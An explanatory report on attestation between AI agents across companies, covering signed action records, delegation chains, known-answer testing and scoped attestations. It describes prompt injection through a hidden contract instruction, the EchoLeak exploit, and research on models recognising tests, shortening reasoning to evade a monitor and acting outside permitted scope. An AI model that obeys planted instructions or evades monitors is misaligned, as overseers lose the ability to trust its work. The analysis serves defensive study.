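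This works less well when the model belongs to somebody else. If C reaches its model through a cloud service, the token should contain an identifier that B can match with an endorsement from the model's provider. B must then trust the provider about which model it is. The draft also recommends computing the hash from the stored file rather than from the numbers in memory, so B must trust the software to load the file unchanged.

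### Records of what an agent did

This kind of token describes C's setup. To vouch for what C did, B needs a record of C's actions, which C's own software usually writes. Sokolov's main proposal is to tie such records to hardware reports.

In Sokolov's example, a person authorises a program to pay one named supplier up to a fixed amount before a deadline. When the program submits a payment, a recorder takes fingerprints of the authorisation, the exact instruction, the payment service's response and the current hardware report, and signs them together. Someone who later has the originals can check that the amount was within the limit and that nobody has used the same record twice. For the contract review, the originals would be B's instructions, the forty clauses and the summaries.

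The link between the record and the hardware report has to run in both directions. If only the record points to the report, someone can write a new record with a different result and point it to the same genuine report. Sokolov therefore also feeds a fingerprint of the result into the measurements that the chip signs, so that a substituted result does not match. Sokolov tested this part of the design in the Veraison run by measuring a different result into the emulated chip, and the verifier rejected the report.

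But the chip signs whatever fingerprint it receives. If C's recorder logs that the text went only to B when it also went elsewhere, the hardware will protect a false record. Sokolov says explicitly that the combination does not turn a self-reported action into "an independently observed fact". The combination helps B only to the extent that the recorder is part of the measured software and B has grounds to trust its code. Linking each record to the previous one makes later changes detectable, but doesn't prevent C's operator from cutting off the end of the chain or showing different chains to different people.

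In August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would host TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), a more commercial version of the idea. TRACE is an open specification for signed records about AI agents, and it combines several existing standards, including the Entity Attestation Token. The security company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute before contributing it to the foundation.

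A sample record in PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the project's page on an index of Python software, describes an agent that processes payments. It contains:

- the name of the model, with a fingerprint of its weights
- the measurement from an AMD processor and a verifier's favourable verdict
- a fingerprint of the policy, with a note that the policy was in "enforce" mode
- the classification of the data, here "confidential"
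- a fingerprint of the transcript of tool calls, and their number, three.

If C's operator produced a transcript months later, B could use such a record for C to confirm that it was the original. The record alone would not show which tools C called or whether the policy contained sensible rules. The fingerprint of the weights is another difficulty, because the model in the sample is Anthropic's and customers do not normally receive its weights. The fingerprint would presumably have to come from Anthropic or a cloud company that hosts the model.

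A TRACE record can show what the measured software recorded, but nothing in the sample record indicates whether the agent paid the right supplier. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, therefore goes too far when he claims that if TRACE came into wide use, people could set limits on agents and "prove what they actually did" (reported in Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

TRACE is also still a developer preview, at version 0.1, and may change in incompatible ways. The Linux Foundation counts nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems can download the same package many times, so the figure is weak evidence of how many companies use it.

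### Who released the output, and who ordered it?

When A receives the summaries, it may need to check that they are the ones C released and that B gave C the job. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) presents a prototype that provides evidence of both. The software that hosts an agent takes a fingerprint of each output and signs the fingerprint together with an expiry time and a one-time number. The model never holds the signing key, so text in the contract cannot make it sign something else.

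The simplest way to record the delegation is for C's side to sign a record that includes a fingerprint of B's record. This has a weakness if somebody steals C's key. B's record isn't secret, so the thief can compute its fingerprint and claim that B ordered work B has never heard of. Liu and Yu therefore require both companies to sign the same statement *τ*:

*τ* = (fingerprint of B's record, C's record)

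*σ* = (Sign_B(*τ*), Sign_C(*τ*))

A thief with only C's key cannot produce B's signature, so A's software rejects the claim, but stealing both keys would still let the thief forge the link. The protection also requires B to be online to sign, and the delegation fails if B refuses or does not respond in time. B's signature means only that B authorised the hand-over, but A might mistake it for approval of the summaries because C's record includes the fingerprint of its output.

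Liu and Yu tested the design with three programs on one laptop, each representing a separate company. For each task, a parent agent looked up a child agent's A2A card and delegated work to that agent. The child called a tool through MCP, and a local Llama 3.1 model wrote the output. All 30 tasks with double signatures passed verification. They took 813.1 milliseconds on average, against 770.8 without evidence, an increase of 5.5 per cent.

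That difference is less precise than it looks. Tasks with a single-signature record took 826.2 milliseconds, longer than those with two signatures, although they involve less work. With 30 tasks in each group, some of the gap is probably due to chance. The direct measurements are more informative. Creating the evidence took 11.6 milliseconds and checking it took 16.7, while the model took 681.3 to write its text. By either measure, the evidence adds little time.

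In a further test on three Amazon servers, all 1,000 valid delegations passed, and a full check took about 5 milliseconds. That time excludes encrypted connections and the key-management services that a company would normally use. Liu and Yu also tried 27,000 malformed delegation histories, and the software rejected all of them. They treat this as a check that they implemented their rules correctly, not as a measure of security against new attacks.

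The scheme depends on the hosting software signing what the agent really released. C's operator controls that software, so A still has to trust C's operator unless a hardware report shows which hosting software is running. Liu and Yu also note that a harmful output gets the same valid signature as a harmless one. They intend the evidence for investigations after something has gone wrong.

### Records that both sides sign

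A dispute between B and C would often come down to one company's log against the other's. B might insist that it told C not to pass the text on, and C's operator might deny it. Mih (2026), in *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions*, another individual draft, proposes an exchange in four steps:

1. B signs a request that names C, fixes the terms of the task and has an expiry time.
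2. C's software verifies B's identity and checks the request against fixed rules at the point where the action would take effect.
3. C's side signs a statement with the result of each rule and the outcome, for example that it executed the request, denied it or escalated it to a person.
4. Each side signs an acknowledgement of the other's statement.

B can then no longer deny having asked, and C's operator cannot claim that the terms were different. C's statement must include a fingerprint of the complete set of rules and a result for every rule in it, even if the result is "not evaluated". If C leaves out an unfavourable result, anyone with the list of rules can see the gap. But C's operator chooses the rules, and a short list of easy ones would produce a record with no failures.

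Refusals leave a record too. If C declines the job because the contract is too sensitive, both sides hold signed proof that B asked and C said no. If C never answers, B can post its half of the record in a public log, marked as unanswered. This is evidence that B asked, but it's much weaker than a signed refusal.

A can easily misread the two signatures. B's signature confirms only that B received the summaries, not that B checked or agreed with them. More importantly, the exchange only protects B and C against each other. If both would benefit from hiding a mistake, they can sign the same false account, and A will hold a valid record of it. Mih has also not yet defined the message format, so two companies could not build compatible versions from the draft alone.

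In *InterSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the term "mutual attestation" for something different. Each agent has an identity card that a registry has signed:

card = Sign_registry(identifier ‖ public key ‖ maximum permissions)

The registry issues a card to an agent only after checking its developer, a fingerprint of its code, its operator and where it runs. Before B and C work together, they exchange cards, and each answers a challenge to prove that it holds the private key for its own card. They then limit the session to permissions that both cards allow.

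The registry checks the code when it issues the card, however, so B learns which code C had then, not which code is answering now. How much this matters depends partly on where C keeps its private key. Zou and colleagues allow anything from an ordinary protected file, which they recommend only for development and testing, to a trusted execution environment. An administrator who could read the file could use the key with different code. In the contract review, the exchange of cards covers authentication and authorisation, but B would still need evidence of how C behaves. Zou and colleagues describe an architecture and leave proofs and performance measurements to later publications.

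### An accurate record of bad work

All of these mechanisms could work perfectly while C does the job badly. Suppose again that the other party has hidden an instruction in clause 14, and C obeys it by leaving the penalty out of its summary of clause 15. Nobody has altered C's software, so the hardware report matches the reference value. A proof of inference would succeed, because the model did produce that summary from that text. C's host signs the summary as genuine, and B's and C's signatures correctly show that B ordered it. A therefore receives a complete set of valid evidence for a summary that could cost the company a lot of money.

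Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak confidential data without the user doing anything. Because the email was ordinary input, a fingerprint of the program would not have revealed the attack.

*On the Relationship Between Remote Attestation and Behavioral Evidence Recording* (Kamimura, 2026) distinguishes whether a system is in a trustworthy state from what it actually did. This individual draft, which lapsed in July, defines no new mechanism. It is mainly useful for its list of what can go wrong even when B has both a hardware report and a log. C may change just after the check. The logging software may have bugs or be set up to leave events out. Someone may also combine a genuine report from one machine with a log from another, which is the problem Sokolov's two-way link addresses.

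Accidental omissions are probably more common than deliberate ones. C's harness may log every tool call and nothing else. If it also sends a copy of each failed prompt to an error-tracking service, as much ordinary software does, the contract could leave the machine without being logged. B could then truthfully sign "C's log contains no transfer to an outside address", but not "C sent the text to nobody else".

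Even a complete log would not tell B whether the summary of clause 15 is right. For that, B has to read clause 15.

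## How can one agent test or observe another?

If B checks C's summary of clause 15 against the clause itself, B can vouch for that one summary. To vouch for anything more general, B has to test C or observe it at work. The table compares three ways of doing so.

| Method | What B must be able to see | Main cost | What B could then sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with known answers | C's answers | Writing good test clauses, and paying C to summarise them | "C summarised 270 of my 300 test clauses correctly." |
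| A published test run | C's answers, and which version of C gave them | The same, plus a second set of calls for anyone who repeats the run | "On this public test, with this seed, C gave these answers on 3 October." |
| Traces of real work | C's log of its steps and tool calls | Getting access, and reading the log | "The log of C's September jobs shows no call to an outside address." |

### Tasks with known answers

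*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) describes an agent that could easily be C. It runs on a small, cheap model and writes fluent legal prose, but it doesn't reliably keep track of which party indemnifies which. The client gets a tidy but false summary, with no error message or delay. Mittal calls this fault "confident-wrong" and suggests that a careful client first send the agent a task whose answer the client already knows.

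B could test C's summaries by rewriting an ordinary indemnity clause so that the buyer indemnifies the supplier, instead of the other way round. B writes down the correct answer, sends C the clause through the same channel as real work, and compares C's summary with the answer. It then does the same with clauses that contain unusual deadlines, exceptions and sums, and keeps every result, including the bad ones. B learns very little from a clause that any model would summarise correctly, so it has to know what mistakes weak agents make. This is partly why good test tasks take a lot of work to write.

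Mittal estimates that such tests need at most one extra call for each new pairing of agent and task. One call may expose an agent that can't do the job at all, but establishing a success rate takes far more. Even 300 trials without a violation only put C's violation rate below about 1 per cent, and at one clause per trial, that is more than seven times the work of A's forty-clause contract.

The test tasks also become less reliable with reuse. C may keep notes from earlier jobs, and C's operator can read the test clauses in its own logs and adjust C's prompt to suit them. If either happens, B needs new clauses.

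### A test that others can repeat

If ten companies want to use C, each would waste effort by writing and running its own tests. B could test C once and share the result, but the companies would then have to trust B. Mittal argues that B should act as a notary, recording a test that others can repeat, rather than as a judge whose opinion of C they must accept.

B first names a public set of test clauses and a seed, a number that determines which clauses a random-number generator picks. B then puts the selected clauses to C, records every question and answer, and signs the transcript together with the date and C's version. B posts the transcript in a public log that accepts additions but no deletions. Anyone can use the seed to pick the same clauses and put them to C again.

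Mittal takes the idea of the log from Certificate Transparency, a system for the certificates that identify websites. Some of the authorities that issue these certificates had turned out to be untrustworthy. Certificate Transparency put their certificates on public record, which let others detect misconduct afterwards but did not make the authorities honest.

A can use a published transcript to mark C's answers again without contacting C, which would expose generous marking by B. To check that C really gave those answers, A has to repeat the run or see a signature from C's side. The hosting software in Liu and Yu's prototype signs each output, so B could not invent C's answers on its own if the transcript included those signatures.

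This is better than asking A to believe B. But Mittal's paper is mainly about the economics of agents that overstate their abilities, and it includes no measurements of live agents. Mittal also concedes that the argument is weaker in several situations, all of which could arise with C.

B has good reason to keep its test clauses secret, because C's operator can train C on a public test or store the answers. But nobody else can repeat a secret test, and Mittal accepts that the trust problem then returns in full. B could publish a fingerprint of the clauses before the test and the clauses themselves afterwards. This would prove that B did not swap the questions after seeing C's answers, and A could then repeat the run. However, C's operator could also read the published clauses, so B could use each set only once.

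Randomness in C's output makes small exaggerations hard to catch, because the seed fixes the questions but C's answers can still vary between runs. Suppose C has a 90 per cent chance of summarising a clause correctly. Two honest runs of 300 clauses could then easily differ by as many as 14 correct answers. If B claims 280 and A's repeat gives 270, A can't tell whether B exaggerated or C happened to do better the first time. B can also point out that C's operator may have changed the model between the runs.

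B can also mislead A without forging anything. It could run the test with twenty seeds and publish only the best result, which would typically be about 280 out of 300 even though C's true average is 270. A could prevent this by insisting on a seed that B doesn't control, such as the numbers from a lottery drawn after B has announced the test. Such a seed would not help if B had picked a collection of short English leases because it knew C handled them well. Mittal acknowledges that a public log catches fabrication but not a subtle bias in the choice of tests.

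Rare behaviour can make an honest B look dishonest. Suppose C leaks a client's text once in 10,000 jobs and B records one of the leaks. If A repeats the test with 300 jobs, it has only about a 3 per cent chance of seeing another. The best evidence of such an event is a signed record made at the time.

Mittal adds that attestation should serve only to save effort, so a client that trusts no vouching agent can still test the provider directly. If C's operator accepts A as a client, A could test C's summaries this way, but it could not test where C sends the text.

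### Reading the traces

A trace is the record C's harness keeps of each step: what went into the model, which tool it called, what it sent to the tool and what came back. To use traces as evidence that C follows a rule, B first decides which events would break the rule. It then gets access to the traces, searches them for those events, and follows a few jobs from start to finish to see whether the traces leave anything out.

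The main difficulty is getting access to the traces. A month of C's traces contains the contracts of C's other clients, so C's operator has good reason to refuse to share them or to redact the text. With redacted traces, B might see that C called a translation service eleven times, but not what it sent. Traces of real work also don't include correct answers to compare against, so B would still have to grade the summaries itself.

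Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) presents AgentTrust, an open-source tool that checks whether an agent keeps to the abilities declared on its agent card. AgentTrust reads traces too, but they come from test questions and not from real jobs. In Red Hat's example, an agent's card lists a single skill, looking up current weather, and AgentTrust uses the card to generate three sorts of question:

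- in scope, such as the weather in Paris
- out of scope, such as a request to schedule a meeting
- near misses, such as how much snow Boston got last winter, which is about weather but not current weather.

A language model then scores each reply between 0 and 1 for how well the agent kept to its declared skill. AgentTrust also retrieves the agent's recorded tool calls from MLflow and compares them with the tools the agent normally uses for in-scope questions. If the agent used a declared tool for a question outside its scope, AgentTrust halves that reply's score. If the agent answered from memory when it should have looked up the weather, the reply scores zero. A single call to an undeclared tool reduces the agent's whole trust score to zero.

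The traces matter most when an agent calls an undeclared tool before refusing an out-of-scope request, because someone who read only the reply would give it full marks. In the contract review, C might paste a penalty clause into a search engine, then decline to say whether the penalty is enforceable under Swiss law.

Red Hat gives no numerical results, so it is unclear how many agents it tested, how many violations AgentTrust missed or how often AgentTrust raised a false alarm. Red Hat also gives no data for its claim that violations cluster around the near misses, though the claim is plausible. It acknowledges that AgentTrust handles only single exchanges, that the model that scores the replies may share the agent's weaknesses, and that an agent with dozens of tools may not use all the legitimate ones during the test.

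AgentTrust can also learn to treat a harmful tool as normal. If C sent every clause to an outside server, that call would appear in every in-scope test and become part of the baseline. AgentTrust asks a language model whether each tool in the baseline fits a declared skill, but a tool with a harmless name might well pass.

An agent can also stay within its declared skill and perform it badly. After a clean AgentTrust run, B could sign "C stayed within its declared skills on these 200 questions", but it would need the known-answer clauses to attest to the quality of C's summaries.

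### Scores that fade with time

All of these results get old. Pelto (2026), in *NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)*, proposes to keep them fresh through continuous scoring by independent observers. It is an individual draft from April 2026, with an expiry date of 6 October, and works roughly like this:

1. C sends a piece of text from its work to a scanner, a measuring service that must not belong to C's operator. C also has to solve a small computing puzzle, which makes it costly to flood the scanner with junk.
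2. The scanner rates the text from 0 to 1 on "coherence drift", "hallucination density" and "alignment friction", where 0 means no measured deviation, and signs the result.
3. C adds its own signature and sends the result to other agents.
4. Each of those agents updates its own trust score for C, without asking a central server.

Between scans, the score *T* decays exponentially:

*T*(*t*) = *T*(*t*₀) · e^(−λ(*t* − *t*₀))

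With the default λ of 0.001 per second, the score halves in a little under twelve minutes. A clean scan adds at most 0.05. If the worst of the three ratings, *M*, reaches 0.3, the other agents instead multiply the score by (1 − 0.4*M*), so a rating of 0.5 lowers C's score by a fifth.

Under these settings, C would need a clean scan about once a minute to stay above 0.7, the threshold for a "trusted" agent. The draft allows slower decay for agents that work less often, but Pelto notes that every scan discloses the text to the scanner's operator. If C submitted clauses from A's contract for scanning, B's statement that C sent the text to nobody else would become false.

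It is also hard to know what the score measures. Pelto asks whether an agent is "currently acting like itself", so the score compares C with its own past. An agent that has always left out penalties could keep doing so and still score highly. The draft lets whoever builds a scanner choose the measuring method. Each operator must publish its method, and the scanners regularly rate a common test input to find any that disagree with the majority. Agreement would show that the scanners measure the same thing, but not that it is related to the quality of summaries. Pelto recognises this "calibration gap" and requires anyone who lacks a tested baseline to disclose the gap and present the scores as indicators of risk, not verdicts.

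C also chooses which text to submit. The puzzle makes junk harder to produce, but C can still submit only its best summaries, or text from a better model. Pelto concedes that the protocol cannot rule out that an agent uses one model for the checks and another for the work.

A single number also doesn't show the reason for a low score. A score of 0.5 could belong to a new agent that has just passed its entrance test, an established agent that had 0.75 and has missed its scans for seven minutes, or an agent with several bad scans. Agent A would probably want to treat these three very differently.

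Agents also don't always change gradually, as the formula implies. C's prompt may stay the same for six weeks and then change in a second. Mittal combines an expiry date with a simpler rule that a new version of the model cancels all earlier evidence. This fits the problem better, but somebody has to find out about the new version, either from C's operator or from a hardware report. In most cases, A would learn more from the date of the last test and the version tested than from a decaying score.

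### When the subject recognises the test

B's test results are useful only if C treats test clauses like real ones. Current models are fairly good at telling when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, came from a test. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because they asked the models outright. They did not measure whether models act on what they notice.

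Other researchers look for signs that a model knows it is being tested while it works through a test. Li and colleagues report that in 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being tested in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo later found such reasoning in 41 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at one reasoning setting and 51 per cent at the highest. Apollo also had little time for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

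Rates of test awareness seem to be rising. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on OpenAI's next system card, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi interprets Google's safety report as also showing a large increase, with an unclear effect on the results. The companies' figures come from different tests and different ways of detecting awareness, so they are a poor basis for ranking the companies. The figures may also be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

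It is much less clear how awareness of being tested changes behaviour. Anthropic measured its models' internal workings to look for cases where this awareness was connected to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found such a connection in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. B would need this information to correct a test score.

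C may behave worse in a test than in real work, although the obvious worry is that it will behave better when it recognises a test. In an OpenAI study described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six models were worse at respecting warnings in a test than in roughly similar real coding work, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61 per cent of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded 23 per cent of the time, presumably because it took the warning for a trick.

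C could make the same mistake. If B's test contract includes a line forbidding anyone to pass the text on, C might take the line for a planted instruction and ignore it, then obey the same line in a real contract. B therefore can't correct for awareness by subtracting a few points from C's score, because the true figure could be higher or lower. The study covers only six models from one company, and the researchers describe the match between test and real work as approximate.

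Observing real work avoids part of this problem, since there is no artificial test for C to recognise and the clauses are the kind that clients really send. But models can still mistake real work for a test. According to Infobae, in 5 to 23 per cent of the real cases, the six models also wrote that they were being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute says in OpenAI's system card that, in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted outside their permitted scope.

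A model may also behave differently because it knows it is being watched. OpenAI found that just telling Astra about a monitor that reads its written reasoning could make it shorten that reasoning, occasionally enough to evade the monitor. If B sees only C's actions, it may not be able to tell deliberately poor work from an honest mistake. B can still count the penalties that C left out, but if C left them out deliberately, the count won't reliably predict how C will do its next job.

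A compromise is to replay real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra write a new one while another model simulated the tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the replays, well below Apollo's figures but far above the 0.76 per cent in the original conversations. The method needs many past jobs and a convincing simulation of the tools, which B would struggle to build if C's operator keeps those tools hidden.

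B has a cheaper way to test clause summaries. It can add five clauses with known answers to each forty-clause contract it sends to C, then remove their summaries before delivering the work to A. This adds about an eighth to C's bill, and after sixty contracts B has 300 marked answers produced under nearly real conditions. The added clauses would have to match each contract's names, style and numbering, since C could easily spot a clause about ship charters in a contract for office chairs.

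## How is an attestation kept within its scope?

Suppose B tests C's summaries of 1,000 clauses and finds 950 correct. B can share this result with A, which plans to use C to summarize a supply contract. But B tested only one version of C on one kind of document, so a hotel chain shouldn't rely on the result when choosing a system to summarize its leases. B therefore writes the limits of its test into the attestation and signs them together with the result, so that nobody can remove a limit without invalidating the signature.

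| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Issuer | B, with the identifier of its signing key |
| Subject | The instance of C that holds a given public key, version 3.2, with fingerprints of its program, prompt and tool list, and the provider's name for the model |
| Property | C summarised 950 of 1,000 test clauses correctly. A correct summary names every party, sum and deadline, and gets right who owes what to whom. |
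| Conditions | Clauses of up to 400 words from English-language supply contracts, with web search switched off |
| Evidence | One test run on 1 and 2 October 2026, with no earlier runs; a fingerprint of the transcript, which A may request |
| Audience | A |
| Permitted use | Deciding whether to accept C's summaries of supply contract 4471 as a draft for a lawyer to read |
| Start and expiry | 09:00 on 5 October to 09:00 on 12 October 2026 |
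| Void if | C's model, prompt or tools change, or B withdraws the attestation at its status address |
| Passing on | A may show it to its auditor. Nobody may base another attestation on it. |

By stating "no earlier runs", B vouches that it did not pick the best of, say, twenty attempts. B is willing to let A rely on the result only until the expiry date.

### Four requests

Before A acts on the attestation, ordinary code in A's software should compare the request with these fields. This check should be done by code rather than A's language model because prompt injection could make the model skip a field. Each later request in the table differs from the one in the top row in a single way.

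| Request on 6 October | Deciding field | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A wants to accept C's summaries of contract 4471 as a lawyer's draft, and C runs version 3.2. | None; everything matches | Accepted |
| D, another company, presents a copy that it got from C's operator. | Audience | Refused |
| C now runs version 3.3. | Subject | Refused |
| A's purchasing agent wants to put C on the list of approved suppliers. | Permitted use | Refused |

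"Accepted" means only that the request is within the limits. A must still decide whether 95 per cent is good enough. At that rate, about two of the forty summaries would be wrong, which may be tolerable if a lawyer checks them against the contract.

The refusals are not equally reliable. D's software can check the audience with certainty by comparing it with its own name. To check the version, it relies on information from C's side, and C's operator might not mention a change. The permitted use is the weakest limit, because A's software has to rely on the purchasing agent's own account of why it wants the attestation.

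### Binding to a reader, an action and a purpose

*Agent Identity URI Scheme* (Rodriguez, 2026) proposes permanent addresses for agents. An organisation vouches for an agent by signing a token that contains the agent's address, the tasks it can do, the times of issue and expiry and, optionally, an audience. A verifier makes nine checks and rejects the token if any fails. If the token names an audience, the verifier must supply its own name, and the two must match exactly. This prevents software that doesn't state who it is from accepting a restricted token by accident.

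If the token names no audience, any verifier may accept it. Rodriguez recommends leaving the audience out for public services and low-risk work, and naming one for tasks such as financial approvals and contract signing. The drawback is that an issuer who forgets the field accidentally creates a token that any verifier may accept.

D's copy would fail under this scheme, but the other two refusals would not happen, because the token has no field for the model, prompt or purpose. C would keep its address after an update, so version 3.3 could use version 3.2's token until it expired.

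Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, ties each attestation to one declared action. An agent that wants to act has no power to carry out the action itself. It must declare the action to a gatekeeper, called the hub, which returns a random identifier and a list of the attestations it requires. In one example, an agent wants to release new software. Separate services for testing, code review and security each sign their findings together with the identifier and an expiry time. The hub then checks, in this order:

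1. whether each signature matches a key it already has on file
2. whether each attestation carries the identifier for this action
3. whether any attestation has expired
4. whether any attestation is missing.

It applies the rule for releasing software only after that. The rule requires, among other things, passing tests that cover at least 80 per cent of the code, and two approvals.

A would declare that it wants to accept C's summaries of contract 4471 as a draft, and B would sign its test result together with the identifier for that action. If the purchasing agent presented the same attestation to get C onto the supplier list, the identifiers would differ and the hub would refuse. This check is stricter than a written statement of permitted use, because software can compare two identifiers without interpreting anything.

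It also takes more work, since B has to sign again for every action. And a new signature doesn't mean there has been a new test. B could sign last year's result with today's identifier and an expiry time five minutes away. The signed facts must therefore include the date of the test, and the hub's rule must take that date into account. Salfeld-Nebgen provides a proof of concept and two worked examples, but no measurements.

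In *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, Li and Xia (2026) propose collecting several parties' statements about one action in a "trust-evidence envelope". The envelope begins with a manifest that fixes the agent, the action, the audience, the relying party and the purpose for which that party may rely on the evidence. Each party adds its own signed statements and cannot overwrite anyone else's. A correction to the manifest creates a new version linked to the old one, so A could not quietly broaden the purpose afterwards.

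Li and Xia distinguish the audience, which may read the evidence, from the relying party, which may act on it. For example, A's auditor may read B's attestation but may not rely on it to hire C. The purpose is still text that somebody has to interpret, and the design is conceptual, with no prototype.

### Handing on less authority

B doesn't only vouch for C. It also gives C authority to read the contract, and under the rule of attenuation this authority may only narrow as agents pass it on. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *NostrAgent*, built a prototype that enforces the rule. Agents publish signed delegations on relays, which are servers that store and forward messages. A verifier starts with the last delegation and works back to the owner, checking seven things at each hand-over:

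1. The new delegation lists no capability that the previous one lacks.
2. It lists no additional resource, such as a file.
3. It lists no additional action.
4. The chain is no longer than its permitted maximum.
5. The new delegation expires no later than the previous one.
6. The agent that signs it is the one that received the previous delegation.
7. The chain never loops back on itself.

For resources and actions, however, an empty set means "unrestricted". Larsen and Moghaddam chose this convention because an owner who first authorises an agent often hasn't yet decided on every resource it may need. The convention becomes a problem when an empty set appears in the middle of a chain:

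| Hand-over | Resources listed | Result of the resource check |
|---|---|---|
| Company to A | {contract 4471} | Start of the chain |
| A to B | { } | Passes, because the empty set is a subset of every set |
| B to C | {contract 4471, payroll file} | Passes, because B's own set counts as unrestricted |

C now holds a valid delegation for the payroll file, which the company never opened to A. The check compares each delegation only with the one before it, so the company's limit stops applying at the second hand-over. This can't happen with capabilities, because NostrAgent rejects an empty capability list.

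Larsen and Moghaddam disclose the weakness and advise operators to restrict resources at every hand-over. A verifier could also solve it by keeping a running list of allowed resources. The list would start with the company's resources, and at each hand-over the verifier would keep only those that the new delegation also allows. An empty set would leave the list unchanged. C could then access only contract 4471, whatever A and B had written.

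Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, sets out a narrowing rule for signed mandates, which a proxy enforces between an agent and its tools. If B holds a mandate and issues a further one to C, C's mandate (marked with a prime) must satisfy

Σ′ ⊆ Σ,  Γ′ ⊇ Γ,  V′ ⊆ V

where Σ is the set of permitted tool calls, Γ the set of conditions and V the period of validity. So permissions and time can only shrink, while conditions can only accumulate. If B may open the contract only during office hours, so may C, and B can add further conditions. B also can't remove human oversight, so a call that needed a person's confirmation under B's mandate still needs it under C's. Racioppi has published a plan for measuring the system's performance but has no results yet.

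Subset rules like these don't limit totals. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of two purchasing agents that share permission to buy one item. Each agent stays within its own limit, but together they buy two. Reserving the item for one agent before the purchase prevents this, because it leaves nothing for the other to buy.

### Why a success rate does not narrow

Racioppi notes that Mandato bounds "authority, not competence". The distinction matters for attestations, because the narrowing rule gives wrong answers when applied to competence.

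Permission for C to read all of A's supply contracts includes the indemnity clauses in them, but C's overall test score may not hold for those clauses. C got 95 per cent of the supply-contract clauses right in B's test. If 50 of the 1,000 test clauses were indemnities, C could have got all 50 wrong and the other 950 right. B's figure would still be accurate, but C would be useless for the clauses that may matter most to A.

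An attestation that C kept a rule in every case also holds for any subset of those cases. If C sent none of the 1,000 clauses to an outside address, it sent none of the 50 indemnities among them to one.

Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *SAGE-CP*, prove how badly a system can do on one group of cases while still meeting its overall target. Suppose the group makes up a share *π* of all cases and has success rate *c*, and the overall success rate is at least 1 − *α*. The remaining cases can't do better than 100 per cent, so

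1 − *α* ≤ *πc* + (1 − *π*), which gives *c* ≥ 1 − *α*/*π*

If *α*/*π* is more than 1, the bound is simply zero. With an overall success rate of 95 per cent, it works out as follows:

| Group's share of all cases | Lowest possible success rate in the group |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 90 per cent |

Large gaps also occur in practice. Akhtar and Tanveer tested image classifiers that return a set of labels meant to include the right one 90 per cent of the time. To save computing time, the system used one model for easy images and consulted more for hard ones. Across ten datasets it met its target on average, at 90.0 per cent, but the average for the worse of the two routes was only 62.3 per cent. Setting a separate threshold for each route raised this to 88.7 per cent but made the sets longer.

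Those figures don't carry over to clause summaries, and a split between easy and hard cases is likely to produce a large gap. But C's operator could easily save money the same way by using a cheap model for every clause that looks simple. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), which covers the statistical method behind these classifiers, warns that a guarantee that holds only on average allows systematic failure in one part of a population.

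B could instead choose the important kinds of clause in advance and report a rate for each. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) gives a medical example of this, in which a predictor must be 95 per cent accurate separately for men under 25, men aged 25 to 35, and so on. Reporting separate rates requires a lot more testing, because even if C got all 50 indemnities right, B could say with 95 per cent confidence only that C's error rate on indemnities was below about 6 per cent.

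The following table shows which conclusions A can draw about the clauses B tested.

| B attests | A concludes | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| C sent none of the 1,000 clauses outside. | It sent none of the 50 indemnities outside. | Yes |
| C got 950 of 1,000 clauses right. | It got 95 per cent of the indemnities right. | No |
| C got 950 of 1,000 clauses right. | It got at most 50 indemnities wrong. | Yes, but that could be all of them |
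| C got at least 95 per cent right in each of ten named kinds, including indemnities. | It got at least 95 per cent of the indemnities right. | Yes |
| C got at least 95 per cent right in each of ten named kinds, including indemnities. | It got at least 95 per cent of the indemnities under Swiss law right. | No |
| In 95 per cent of summaries, C got every party, sum and deadline right. | In at least 95 per cent, it got every deadline right. | Yes |

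A can therefore keep the 95 per cent rate if it expects less of each summary, but not if it picks out particular clauses. It could reasonably expect about 95 per cent of clauses chosen at random from the 1,000 to be right, but the clauses it worries about are not a random selection.

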